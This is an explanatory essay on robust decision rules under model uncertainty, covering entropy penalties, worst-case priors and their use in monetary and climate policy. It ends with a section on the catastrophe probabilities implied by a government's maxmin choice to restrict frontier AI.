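Hansen and Sargent's method requires only one fully specified model, the *baseline model*. It also allows other probability distributions, with a penalty that grows with their distance from the baseline. The usual measure of distance is *relative entropy*. If π is the baseline distribution and p an alternative, relative entropy is the average of log(p(s)/π(s)) under p. It is zero when the distributions agree and larger when less data from p would be needed to show that the baseline is wrong.

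An act with utility u(s) in state s then has the value

min over p of [Σ p(s)u(s) + ξ Σ p(s) log(p(s)/π(s))].

A smaller ξ makes distortions cheaper, so the policymaker guards against models further from the baseline. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one state to another cannot lower the total. This requires u(s) + ξ log(p(s)/π(s)) to be equal in all states, and solving for p gives

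p\*(s) = π(s) exp(−u(s)/ξ) / Σ π(t) exp(−u(t)/ξ), with the sum running over all states t.

This formula is known as *exponential tilting*. It multiplies each baseline probability by a factor that is larger where utility is lower.

The states can themselves be models. Suppose the baseline gives probability 0.1 to a bad model, in which a policy is worth 0, and 0.9 to a good model, in which it is worth 10. At ξ = 5, the bad model's weight stays at 0.1 and the good model's falls to 0.9 × exp(−2), or about 0.122. The worst-case probability of the bad model is therefore 0.1/0.222, or about 0.45.

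| Penalty ξ | Worst-case probability of the bad model | Expected utility under that probability | Value including the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.10 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 0 | 2.3 |

The last column equals −ξ log Σ π(s) exp(−u(s)/ξ). The smooth model gives the same value when beliefs are π and ambiguity aversion θ is 1/ξ. We therefore can't tell from choices alone whether a policymaker distrusts the baseline weights or accepts them and dislikes ambiguity.

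Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) show in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* that extra risk aversion can also produce the same behaviour. Whether the behaviour comes from risk aversion or from doubts about the model matters for policy. Investors demand high returns for holding risky assets, and economists have traditionally needed very high risk aversion to explain this. QuantEcon's teaching page *Doubts or Variability?* describes a 2009 finding by Barillas and colleagues that modest doubts about the model can substitute for much of that risk aversion. High returns on risky assets might then reflect the value of removing investors' doubts rather than of smoothing out booms and recessions.

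### Penalties and fixed prior sets

With a fixed prior set, the worst-case probability in this example doesn't depend on how much is at stake. If the set contains every distribution whose relative entropy from the baseline is at most 0.41, the highest probability of the bad model is about 0.45, whether the good model is worth 1, 10 or 20. With a penalty of ξ = 5 instead, the worst-case probability rises with the stakes, from 0.12 when the good model is worth 1 to 0.45 when it is worth 10 and 0.86 when it is worth 20.

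The set with an entropy limit fits Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. The penalty gives variational preferences, under which a person's ranking of acts can change when all utilities are multiplied by the same number.

For a single decision problem, penalizing entropy and limiting it can still lead to the same choice. Hansen and colleagues treat the penalty ξ as the Lagrange multiplier on the entropy limit η. In the example, the policy's value is 7.53 with the penalty term included, and subtracting that term, 5 × 0.408, leaves 5.49, the policy's lowest expected utility over the set. But a researcher who estimates ξ in one problem and uses it in another with higher stakes in effect uses a larger set.

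Maxmin expected utility doesn't explain where an applied economist should get the prior set, and Hansen and colleagues present the entropy limit as an answer to this problem. They also show when a robust rule has a supporting prior in a problem that unfolds over time. If the order in which the policymaker and the imaginary opponent move makes no difference, the robust rule is also the best rule for someone who is sure of one particular distorted model. The distortion in that model changes with economic conditions, but the policymaker treats it as outside their control. An analyst can write this model down and examine it like any other.

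Fear of a wrong model doesn't always change the decision. In a forecasting example from *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the baseline forecast error is normally distributed and the loss is half the squared error. If ξ is twice the variance of the error, the worst-case model doubles that variance, but the best forecast is still the baseline average. If ξ is no greater than the variance, the opponent can make the expected loss infinite, so the method can't be used to choose a forecast.

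### How easily data would expose the worst case

The penalty ξ has no obvious natural size. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend choosing it using *detection error probabilities*. These describe an analyst who sees a sample of data and picks whichever model, baseline or worst-case, makes the data more probable. The detection error probability is the average of two error rates: how often the analyst picks the worst-case model when the baseline is true, and how often they pick the baseline when the worst-case model is true. It is 50 percent if the data don't help tell the models apart, and close to zero if the models are easy to tell apart.

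For example, suppose shocks to the economy have a mean of 0 under the baseline and −0.2 under the worst-case model, with a standard deviation of 1 under both. The analyst picks the worst-case model when the sample average is below −0.1, halfway between the two means. The average of n independent observations has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so each error rate is the probability that a normal variable falls more than 0.1√n standard deviations below its mean.

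| Quarterly observations | Length of record | Detection error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | About 6 years | 31% |
| 100 | 25 years | 16% |
| 400 | 100 years | 2% |

An analyst can also work backwards from an error probability to ξ. If each standard deviation of the shock changes utility by k, exponential tilting shifts the shock's mean by k/ξ standard deviations in the harmful direction, so a shift of 0.2 corresponds to ξ = 5k. For an analyst with 100 observations who wants to guard against any shift with an error probability of at least 10 percent, the largest such shift is about 0.26, and ξ is about 3.9k.

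This makes the penalty easier to interpret, but someone still has to decide which error probability is high enough to take a model seriously. A high error probability also shows only that the data can't rule a model out, which isn't in itself a reason to believe it. This matters most for rare events. If a crisis has a 1 percent chance each year under the baseline and a 3 percent chance under the worst-case model, 25 years of data leave an error probability of about 34 percent, so we can't reliably tell the two models apart even though one makes a crisis three times as likely.

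*Estimation Under Ambiguity* studies models in which even unlimited data leave several parameter values possible, so the researcher's prior continues to affect the answer. It proposes using the estimate that does best in the worst case over a neighbourhood of priors around a benchmark. The researcher has to choose the size of that neighbourhood by judgment about the prior, because no amount of data can determine it.

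### An economy that policy can barely move

Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, computed robust interest-rate rules for a two-equation model of the United States. One equation describes how higher output raises inflation, and the other how higher real interest rates reduce output. The central bank follows a *Taylor rule*, which sets the interest rate as a sum of inflation and the *output gap* (the percentage by which output exceeds its potential), each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. Inflation and the interest rate are measured relative to their targets or normal levels.

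| What the policymaker doubts | Coefficient on inflation | Coefficient on the output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Model and shocks, with squared losses | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Model and shocks, with loss set by the largest deviation | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| All the model's equations, which may change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Only the links between interest rates, output and inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

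Taylor's original rule had coefficients of 1.5 on inflation and 0.5 on the output gap. If inflation is one percentage point above target and output is at its potential, the policymaker without doubts raises the interest rate by 2.71 points, while a policymaker following the most aggressive robust rule raises it by 6.42.

Onatski and Stock explain the aggressive rules by the policymaker's worst fear, which is an economy that is unstable when left alone and barely responds to monetary policy. In such an economy, only large changes in the interest rate could keep inflation under control. If the economy is instead close to the baseline, the same rules make it highly volatile. A central bank can apply Good's check by asking whether its record is compatible with monetary policy having so little effect.

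The maxmin approach does not always produce aggressive rules. When Onatski and Stock allowed only permanent errors in the model's equations, the robust rules became less aggressive, and the coefficient on inflation fell towards 1. In a simpler model, where the policymaker was uncertain only about how strongly output affects inflation, every rule that was optimal without this uncertainty was already as robust as any rule could be. No rule could guarantee stability if the range of uncertainty included an economy in which output has no effect on inflation.

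For the rule with coefficients 3.2 and 2.3, Onatski and Stock used the largest prior set for which any rule of this type could guarantee a stable economy. That set allowed errors of about 0.8 standard errors in the estimated equations, and statistical evidence rarely rules out errors that small. If the set allowed errors of two standard errors, no Taylor rule could guarantee stability, and the worst-case loss would be infinite for all of them. The size of the set therefore depended on what policy could achieve and is little guide to which models are plausible. Onatski and Stock acknowledge that using the largest possible set might be too conservative.

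Later researchers tried to base the set on evidence. Onatski and Williams estimated the uncertainty in a small model of the US economy, including its parameters, lags and real-time data. They concluded that the earlier aggressive rules probably resulted from overemphasizing slow-moving changes in the economy. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003), at the Federal Reserve Board, tested robust rules in a model of how US inflation rose in the 1970s and later fell. Robustness helped only when they tailored it carefully to the problem, and the approach with the fewest assumptions about the form of the error produced policy that reacted too strongly.

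### An economy that shocks move too much

Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, uses a model in which households and firms look ahead when they make decisions. The uncertain parameters are σ, which is lower when spending responds more strongly to interest rates, and κ, which is higher when inflation responds more strongly to the output gap. The estimates are 0.157 for σ and 0.024 for κ, and Giannoni lets each parameter vary by two standard errors in either direction.

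He first finds the best plan for each possible pair of parameter values. He then uses the slopes of the loss to find a candidate for the worst pair, and looks for a Taylor rule that implements the best plan for that pair. Finally, he checks numerically whether any other pair gives a higher loss under that rule. If none does, the rule and the pair form a saddle point.

The worst case combines the lowest σ, 0.092, with the highest κ, 0.031. This makes policy unusually powerful, the opposite of what Onatski and Stock's policymaker fears. But the shocks that policy has to offset are also more powerful, and the central bank doesn't fully offset them because it dislikes large changes in interest rates. At the estimated values, Giannoni's formulas imply that the interest rate should move by about 96 percent as much as the *natural rate*, the real interest rate that would keep output at its potential.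 In the worst case, it should move by about 99 percent as much. Inflation and output then move less for a given shock, so a rule that responds only to them needs much larger coefficients to produce the required change in the interest rate.

Both studies therefore recommend strong responses, but for nearly opposite reasons. An observer who saw only the rule could not tell whether the central bank feared that policy was too weak or that shocks were too strong. In Giannoni's formulas, the worst case also changes to the highest σ and the lowest κ if the persistence of the shocks rises from its estimated value of 0.35 to above about 0.76.

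Giannoni's supporting prior assigns probability 1 to the worst pair of parameter values, a belief hardly anyone could hold. If the estimation errors were normal and independent, the chance that both parameters were at least this far from their estimates in these directions would be about 1 in 2,000. Giannoni's follow-up paper, *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, also allows for uncertainty about the shocks. The robust rule was again likely to respond more strongly, and uncertainty could make the current interest rate depend more on past rates.

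A rule based on an implausible worst case may have good effects, because households and firms respond to how the central bank behaves. *Model Uncertainty and Monetary Policy* studies a central bank that cannot commit to future policy and therefore tends to stabilize inflation too little. Fear that its model is wrong makes the bank fight inflation more assertively, which partly corrects this problem even if the worst-case model is false.

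The central bank may instead be unsure what the public expects. *Robustly Optimal Monetary Policy with Near-Rational Expectations* (2010) studies policy that does well as long as people's beliefs are close to the model's predictions. The best long-run inflation target is the same as under fully rational expectations, but policy should depend even more on past conditions. Recent papers that cite *Robustly optimal monetary policy in a microfounded new Keynesian model* include a 2025 study of robust policy in behavioural models by Di Bartolomeo and Serpieri, and a 2026 article on robust policy and bounded rationality by Deák, Levine and colleagues.

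### Senseless priors and missing doubts

In 2001, Sims reviewed earlier versions of these monetary-policy studies. Besides objecting that maxmin choices can lead to a sure loss, he had two complaints about how economists were using worst-case priors.

Sims first objected to treating maxmin as a standard when it is only a shortcut. He thought a maxmin calculation could usefully suggest a prior that the policymaker had not considered, or show that an ordinary procedure rests on beliefs nobody would defend. But the policymaker should then compare the result with a direct assessment of their beliefs and discard it if it makes no sense. Sims accepted that a shopper choosing a washing machine might reasonably skip this step, but he held central banks to a stricter standard. He also criticized Hansen and Sargent for giving policymakers the same worst-case prior that they used to describe the public's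 behaviour, since a pessimistic prior may describe how people act without being good advice for a central bank.

Hansen and Sargent regard worst-case probabilities as worth inspecting but not as beliefs. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, they reply that the baseline probabilities are not confident beliefs either, since researchers often choose a baseline prior for convenience. Minimizing over alternatives shows which parts of that prior matter most for the decision, and so where further thought would be most valuable.

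This is a good defence of computing the worst case, but a weaker one of following the resulting rule once everyone has judged the worst-case model absurd. The policymaker would then need another reason to use the rule, such as that it does little harm if the baseline is right. In the stimulus example, the rule raises expected loss under the baseline from 0.20 to 0.25. Onatski and Stock's most aggressive rule makes the baseline economy highly volatile.

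Sims's other complaint was that the studies examined minor doubts and ignored major ones. They allowed for errors in the coefficients of approximately linear models, but Sims thought two other questions mattered much more:

- Does inflation affect output in the long run? The evidence was weak and pointed both ways, but the studies either ruled out such an effect or assumed that output above its normal level was as bad as output below it.
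- Could the economy fall into a deflationary spiral that the central bank cannot stop? Once interest rates are close to zero, control of prices passes largely to the government's tax and spending decisions. All the studies left out both the lower limit on interest rates and this role for fiscal policy.

Sims also showed how a model's form can hide the effects of uncertainty. Suppose the gap in the stimulus example is usually 10 units and varies by about 1 unit. With even odds on the two effects, the bank applies 0.8 units of stimulus per unit of gap. Uncertainty therefore lowers the usual amount of stimulus from 10 units to 8, and the response to a one-unit change in the gap from 1 unit to 0.8. A model that describes only departures from the usual level includes the second reduction but not the first, which is ten times as large.

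An entropy penalty can't add doubts that are missing from the baseline. Exponential tilting multiplies baseline probabilities, so an event with zero probability under the baseline also has zero probability in the worst case, however small ξ is. If the baseline has no lower bound on interest rates, neither does the worst-case model, so it contains no deflationary trap caused by that bound. The calculation can find the most harmful error only among the kinds the modeller has allowed. Hansen and Sargent's reply does not address this complaint, because inspecting the worst case won't reveal a danger that the model leaves out.

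Policymakers could instead assign probabilities to all the models, including the ones in dispute, but Onatski and Stock consider this impractical for realistic models because it would require detailed priors about many parameters. Treating all parameter values as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how the modeller defines the parameters. Policymakers may also fear a breakdown from a source that nobody has identified. Sims replied that Glenn Rudebusch had already used explicit probabilities to evaluate several kinds of uncertainty, in models at least as large as those in the robust studies. Sims welcomed better maxmin calculations as a tool for assessing uncertainty, as long as they did not replace the assessment.

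### When every listed model may be wrong

Early work on robustness often combined ambiguity about which model on a list is right with the fear that none of them is. More recent theory separates the two. In the 2023 article version of *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent argue that well-known axioms for penalty-based preferences describe ambiguity about which model is right, although their own work on misspecification, the fear that none is, had inspired those axioms. The 2026 version notes that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extended the axioms in 2025 to include concern about misspecification.

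One of Hansen and Sargent's proposals uses a set of priors for doubt about which listed model is right, and an entropy penalty for doubt about whether any of them is. Suppose one model gives a crisis a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.3. A policy is worth 0 in a crisis and 10 otherwise. A maxmin policymaker who trusts the list uses 0.3 and values the policy at 7. If the policymaker also fears that each model is wrong, with a penalty of ξ = 20, the second model is still the worse one, but tilting raises its crisis probability to 0.41. The policy is then worth 6.4, including the penalty. The worst-case probability is now outside the listed models' range, so checking whether 0.3 is plausible would no longer be enough.

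A different proposal uses one penalty for doubts about each model and another for doubts about the weights on the models. If the policymaker is equally worried about both, the penalties are equal. Separating the doubts then does not change the choice, provided utility depends only on the outcome. For example, with even baseline odds on the two models, the average probability of a crisis is 0.2. Tilting this average directly with ξ = 20 gives 0.29, and so does tilting each model and then the weights.

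Epstein and Schneider used rectangular sets to keep choices consistent over time. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* warns that enlarging the set in their way can leave a degenerate decision problem once the second doubt is added and the set must also cover unspecified errors. It therefore uses their construction only to build the list of specific models, and handles all other errors with a penalty. This keeps the worst-case prior available for Good's check and lets the policymaker confirm that the chosen rule is *admissible*, meaning that no other rule does at least as well under every model and better under some. A rule that is uniquely best under some prior is always admissible, even if nobody believes that prior.

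## Worst-case probabilities in climate policy

Some climate economists use the same kind of penalty as Hansen and Sargent and publish the resulting worst-case probabilities beside the baseline ones, so readers can apply Good's check. The check is harder here than in monetary policy, because nobody has observed a modern economy after two or three degrees of global warming.

These economists usually imagine a *social planner* who chooses the world's emissions, weighing the benefits of fossil fuels against the later damage. They often summarize the result with the *social cost of carbon*, the present value of the damage from one more ton of emissions. A tax equal to this cost would make emitters take the damage into account.

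### Climate models and damage functions

Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2021), in *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy*, give their planner 144 climate models and twenty damage functions.

Each of the 144 climate models combines one of nine models of how emissions raise the amount of carbon in the atmosphere with one of sixteen models of how that carbon raises temperature. In every combination, a burst of emissions has its greatest effect on temperature after about a decade, and the effect then hardly fades. Each combination is therefore reduced to one number, the lasting warming per trillion tons of carbon. In a similar collection of models, this number averages 1.72 degrees Celsius and mostly lies between 0.88 and 2.52. All the combinations have the same baseline probability.

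A damage function gives the share of economic output lost at each level of warming. The twenty functions agree up to 2 degrees of warming. When warming y exceeds 2 degrees, each function lowers the logarithm of output by an extra γ(y − 2)²/2, where γ takes twenty equally spaced values from 0 to 1/3. At 3 degrees, output is about 15 percent lower under the steepest function than under the mildest. Each function has a baseline probability of 1/20.

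The planner doesn't know which function is right until a random event reveals it between 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming. The annual probability of this event is about 2 percent at 1.6 degrees and about a third at 1.9 degrees. An early event is worse because the steep part of the curve then begins immediately. If it happens at 1.5 degrees, the difference in output between the steepest and mildest functions at 3 degrees grows to about 31 percent.

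Two penalties limit how far the worst case can move from these baseline probabilities. Barnett and colleagues set ξₐ, which covers the weights on the climate models, to 0.01. For ξᵣ, which covers the damage functions, the timing of the event and random shocks to temperature, they try values of 5, 1 and 0.3, with lower values representing more caution.

The penalty on the climate models raises the average warming per trillion tons by about 0.26 degrees. Doubts about the temperature shocks add almost nothing when ξᵣ is 5, but another 0.07 degrees when it is 1 and 0.23 when it is 0.3. The steeper damage functions also get more weight.

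With ξᵣ = 1, the planner emits about 20 percent less than a planner who trusts the baseline, even before warming reaches 1.5 degrees. The social cost of carbon is 20 to 30 percent higher. In this model, the social cost at a given level of warming and consumption is inversely proportional to the planner's emissions, so cutting emissions by 20 percent raises the social cost by 25 percent.

### Why some damage functions gain weight

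By exponential tilting, the worst-case weight on each damage function is proportional to

(1/20) × exp(−V/ξᵣ),

where V is the planner's welfare from the moment the event reveals that function. V already takes account of the planner's best response to the news, so a function gains weight only to the extent that it does harm the planner can't avoid.

For example, suppose three damage functions are equally likely. Welfare after the event is 0 if damages are mild, −1 if they are moderate and −1.3 if they are steep.

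| Penalty ξᵣ | Weight on mild | Weight on moderate | Weight on steep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

At ξᵣ = 1, the mild function loses more than half its weight to the other two. If the planner could not cut emissions after bad news, welfare might instead be −1.5 with moderate damages and −3 with steep ones, and the steep function would have a weight of 0.79.

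The planner in the 2021 study responds in much the same way. The best level of emissions after the event drops sharply as γ rises from zero, then levels off. Once damages are moderately steep, the planner allows little further warming, so an even steeper curve adds little harm. The outcome is very different under the mildest damage functions, because the planner can increase emissions.

Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2020), in *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change*, report worst-case probabilities for two damage functions, each with a baseline probability of one half. The low-damage function approximates the work of the economist William Nordhaus, with a loss of about 2 percent of income at 3 degrees of warming. The high-damage function is steeper, as the economist Martin Weitzman had argued it should be. The worst-case probability of low damages stays at 0.50 for the first fifty years,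 then falls to 0.46 by year 75 and 0.42 by year 100. It changes late because the two functions give the same damages until warming reaches a threshold, and the planner's emissions are low enough to delay that warming.

Although 0.42 is not far from one half, the planner's emissions are close to those of a planner who is certain that damages are high. This is because high damages do most harm if the climate is also very sensitive to carbon, so the worst case gives extra probability to that combination, which the damage weights alone don't show. The worst-case distribution shifts strongly towards sensitive climates if damages are high, and much less if they are low. Checking the worst case therefore requires the joint probabilities of damages and climate sensitivity, not just the weights on each list. Uncertainty accounts for about half the social cost of carbon in this model.

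### Judging weights that data cannot test

Barnett and colleagues use Good's check to choose the penalties. If the worst-case weights seem too extreme, the penalty is too light. In the 2021 study, they consider the shift among climate models reasonable because the weight remains spread across the models rather than concentrated on the most sensitive ones. They call the damage weights at ξᵣ = 0.3 "arguably extreme" and find those at 5 and 1 harder to dismiss.

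Detection error probabilities can't help in choosing among the damage weights. All twenty functions predict the same damage until the event, so earlier data can't distinguish one set of weights from another. The error probability is 50 percent even for a worst case that puts all its weight on the steepest function.

Evidence on the climate's sensitivity to carbon accumulates slowly. Barnett and colleagues (2020) cite a 2007 judgment that uncertainty in climate projections had not narrowed appreciably in thirty years, and they leave learning out of their model partly for that reason. Giving 144 models equal weight also assumes that they are equally plausible.

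Whether a penalty seems reasonable depends on which doubts the modeller applies it to. These penalties look less moderate if the planner also doubts forecasts of productivity growth, a more familiar quantity. A penalty of ξᵣ = 5 would then lower the average growth shock by about 0.7 standard deviations, which Barnett and colleagues acknowledge a reader might dismiss as too extreme. The shift is inversely proportional to the penalty, so ξᵣ = 1, which produces the 20 percent cut in emissions, would lower the average by about 3.6 standard deviations. Barnett and colleagues leave these doubts out of the climate calculation, where the shifts in the shocks are considerably smaller.

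The published weights may also not form a single prior. The planner in the 2020 paper never learns about damages, so a single prior would give the low-damage function the same probability throughout. Its worst-case weight instead falls from 0.50 to 0.42, because more is at stake as warming approaches the range where the functions differ. Barnett and colleagues recognize that such weights are hard to assess by Good's standard. To find a single worst-case prior, an analyst has to solve for the least favourable distribution over the whole period at once, including the penalty.

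Hansen (2026), in *Robust Policy Assessment and Intertemporal Valuation*, recommends varying the penalty and inspecting the worst-case distribution each time. He also recommends introducing one kind of doubt at a time to find out which matters most. This makes the analyst's judgment easier to examine, but the analyst still has to decide when a worst-case distribution is too extreme.

### Different rules and different doubts

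A maxmin planner whose prior set contains every distribution over the twenty damage functions would put all the weight on the steepest one, and the other nineteen would have no effect on the value of a policy. Barnett and colleagues compare their method with a 2018 study by John Hassler and colleagues, which evaluates policies only at the ends of a range for climate sensitivity and a range for damages. Barnett's group calls this a simple form of robust decision making that allows any probabilities. The entropy penalty instead keeps some weight on every model. This matters because, as *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* warns, attending only to bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in more normal conditions.

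Changing what the planner doubts can also change the result, even if the decision rule stays the same. *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) keeps the twenty damage functions and the entropy penalty but lets the planner fund research into a technology that would make the economy carbon-neutral. The planner also doubts the estimates of productivity and of how soon the technology will arrive. In this version, caution reduces emissions only modestly but greatly increases research spending.

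| Doubts included | Research as a share of output, ξ = 0.1 | Research as a share of output, ξ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Climate | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| Damages | 0.67% | 0.71% |
| Productivity | 0.61% | 0.58% |
| Technology | 1.23% | 2.23% |
| All of these | 1.44% | 3.34% |

Doubts about technology have two opposing effects on research spending. In the worst-case model, the breakthrough comes later, which makes research less rewarding. But a breakthrough would remove much of the uncertainty the planner dislikes, which makes success more valuable. The second effect is larger over most of the range the researchers studied, so the planner spends more.

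With very light penalties, the delay matters more. In a version where the technology is the only possible breakthrough or surprise, research spending rises from 0.75 percent of output when the planner has no doubts to 2.88 percent at ξ = 0.01, then falls to 1.55 percent at ξ = 0.007 because the planner is so pessimistic that success seems almost out of reach. A more cautious planner therefore doesn't always do more to prevent the danger.

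Research gives the 2026 planner another way to respond to doubt, which helps explain the smaller cut in emissions. The planner is also less cautious than the one who cut emissions by 20 percent in the 2021 study. Both papers translate their penalties into an equivalent degree of risk aversion under certain conditions, and ξ = 0.05 in the 2026 paper and ξᵣ = 5 in the 2021 study both correspond to 21. The more cautious planner in the table therefore matches the least cautious one in the 2021 study. The 20 percent cut came from a penalty one fifth as large, which implies more caution. The two papers also model the cost of reducing emissions differently, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the wider set of doubts.

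### Who chooses the list

The climate models come from published comparisons by climate scientists, but Barnett and colleagues chose the damage functions themselves, and their list has changed. The 2020 paper had two functions. An April 2021 draft had three, including one called extreme, which cut productive capacity by a third at 3 degrees of warming. Barnett and colleagues offered no new evidence about how likely any of the three was. By August 2021, the list had grown to twenty.

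These changes affected the baseline as well as the worst case. The baseline probability of the function with no extra curvature fell from 0.50 in 2020 to 0.05 in August 2021, although the next few functions on the longer list are only slightly steeper. A century of worst-case tilting in the 2020 paper lowered that function's probability only from 0.50 to 0.42. The April draft notes that Nordhaus's own treatment of uncertainty makes the steeper functions very unlikely. A critic might therefore reject the baseline before considering the worst case.

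Publishing both sets of weights makes such a challenge easier, because readers can see by what factor tilting has changed each weight. After 100 years in the 2020 paper, tilting has multiplied the odds of high damages by 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4. Someone who gives high damages a baseline probability of 10 percent can multiply those odds by the same factor to get a worst-case probability of about 13 percent. This is approximate, because a planner who started from 10 percent would emit more and so have more to lose if damages turned out to be high.

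To get an exact answer, the critic has to solve the planner's problem again. Barnett and colleagues have put the code for the 2021 study online, and their notebook *Uncertain environmental and economic damages* lists the range of curvatures and the assumptions about the revealing event. Outsiders can change these and check whether the conclusions still hold. The researchers themselves moved the temperature range in which the event occurs from 1.5–2 degrees to 1.75–2.25 degrees. The planner's emissions followed a similar pattern, but the cuts came at higher temperatures. The published volume also includes a formal comment by Reguant (2021).

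A kind of damage that isn't on the list is harder to notice. All twenty functions reduce the level of output, but warming might also slow economic growth. Barnett and colleagues explored this possibility in 2020, using estimates from a cross-country comparison. With this damage included, even a planner with no aversion to ambiguity initially emitted only 2.4 billion tons of carbon a year, and the social cost was $240 per ton of carbon (about $65 per ton of carbon dioxide). An ambiguity-averse planner emitted 1.4 billion tons, and the social cost was $411.

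The researchers doubt that estimates driven partly by hot, poor countries apply to the whole world and present the result as a reason to study growth damages more closely. They may be right to leave such damages out of the 2021 list, but a reader could not tell from the 2021 study's worst-case weights alone that they had been left out.

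## The probability of catastrophe implied by a maxmin choice to restrict AI

Unlike the climate planners, who publish their worst-case probabilities for readers to judge, a government that restricts frontier AI (the most capable AI systems) may give no probability of catastrophe and say only that it is guarding against the worst plausible case. If it follows the maxmin rule, its choice still implies a minimum for the highest probability of catastrophe in its prior set, which depends on how the government values the possible outcomes.

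### The break-even probability

Let restriction have utility 0. Development has utility B if it succeeds and −L if it ends in catastrophe, where B and L are both positive. Under a prior that gives catastrophe a probability of p, development is worth

(1 − p)B − pL = B − p(B + L).

This equals zero when p = B/(B + L), which is the *break-even probability*. Development is worth less as p rises, so a maxmin chooser values it at the upper probability of catastrophe, p_max. The chooser therefore restricts only if

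p_max ≥ B/(B + L).

If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the upper probability must be at least 1 percent. If it is 999 times the benefit, 0.1 percent is enough.

A choice to restrict reveals nothing about the lower probability or a best guess. With L = 99B, a government restricts whether its priors range from 0.001 to 2 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. In the first case, its best guess might be 0.1 percent, which would make development worth 0.9B and restriction worth nothing. A decision to develop is more informative because it implies that the probability of catastrophe is at most 1 percent under every prior in the set.

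With only two acts, restriction is also optimal under the single prior in the set that makes catastrophe most likely. A maxmin government with priors from 0.001 to 2 percent therefore makes the same choice as one that is sure the probability is 2 percent, so an observer can't tell them apart.

### Implicit odds

Milton Friedman, following Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that an observer can calculate subjective probabilities from regulators' decisions about AI. He replies that an observer could do the same for Sunstein's own two Labrador retrievers, and that such calculations don't show that anyone knows the odds.

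Friedman's claim is too strong for a maxmin chooser because, given the stakes, the decision to restrict implies a lower bound on the upper probability of catastrophe, not a single probability. If L = 99B, a minister can't consistently restrict AI on maxmin grounds and also be certain that the unknown probability of catastrophe is below half a percent. If every prior in the set counts as plausible, as in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), the minister must accept that a probability of 1 percent or more is plausible.

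Some defenders of precaution take such a position openly. Sunstein discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who adapts John Rawls's conditions for looking only at the worst outcome. The chooser must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes the chooser could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. In the formula, small gains and terrible outcomes make B small relative to L, which lowers the break-even probability. The realism condition requires p_max to be more than negligible, and how much more depends on B/(B + L).

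The break-even probability can also show when the choice of decision rule matters. Suppose analysts agree that the probability of catastrophe lies between 1 and 5 percent but can't narrow it further.

| Loss relative to benefit | Break-even probability | Which option the priors favour |
|---|---|---|
| L = 199B | 0.5% | All favour restriction |
| L = 49B | 2% | They disagree; maxmin restricts |
| L = 9B | 10% | All favour development |

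Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when uncertainty has bounds like these, but finds the analysis inadequate when there are none. Without bounds, the prior set contains every prior and p_max is 1. A maxmin chooser then restricts AI whatever the stakes are, so an observer can't infer anything about the stakes from the choice.

### When restriction has its own risks

So far we have assumed that restriction is perfectly safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might prevent. Without it, civilization would also remain exposed to other dangers, and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

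Suppose restriction leads to the same catastrophe with probability q, perhaps because a less careful developer takes the lead. Restriction is then worth −qL, and its lowest value is at the upper probability q_max. A maxmin chooser restricts only if

p_max ≥ (B + q_max L)/(B + L).

The right side equals q_max + (1 − q_max) × B/(B + L). If L = 99B and q_max = 5 percent, the right side is 5 percent plus 95 percent of 1 percent, or 5.95 percent. When L is this much larger than B, the level of risk from development matters much less than whether it exceeds the risk that remains under restriction.

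In two recent models of AI pauses, a large risk of catastrophe remains even with a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the remaining risk depends on whether everyone pauses and on how long AI's takeoff, its period of rapid advance, would last at full speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed and 40 percent after a 12-month pause. In the last column of the table, q_max equals the remaining risk in each case, and L = 99B.

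| Restriction | Remaining risk | Upper probability needed to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual 24-month pause, 18-month takeoff | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| Mutual 24-month pause, 36-month takeoff | 26.1% | 26.8% |
| Leader pauses alone, 18-month takeoff | 29% | 29.7% |
| Leader pauses alone, 36-month takeoff | 49% | 49.5% |
| 12-month pause in *Risk Ceilings* | 40% | 40.6% |

A pause delays the benefits of AI but gives up only some of them, so the exact threshold lies between the last two columns. A government that accepted the assumptions of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* would pause, since 75 percent is far above 40.6 percent.

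The formula holds whether or not p and q vary independently, because maxmin takes the minimum for each act separately. If they don't vary independently, the two upper probabilities may never occur in the same prior. Suppose one adviser thinks development has a 5.5 percent risk and restriction none, while another thinks development has a 1 percent risk and restriction 5 percent. With L = 99B, development is worth −4.5B at worst and restriction −4.95B, so the government develops. An observer who assumed that restriction was safe would conclude that the government's upper probability of catastrophe under development was at most 1 percent, when it is 5.5 percent.

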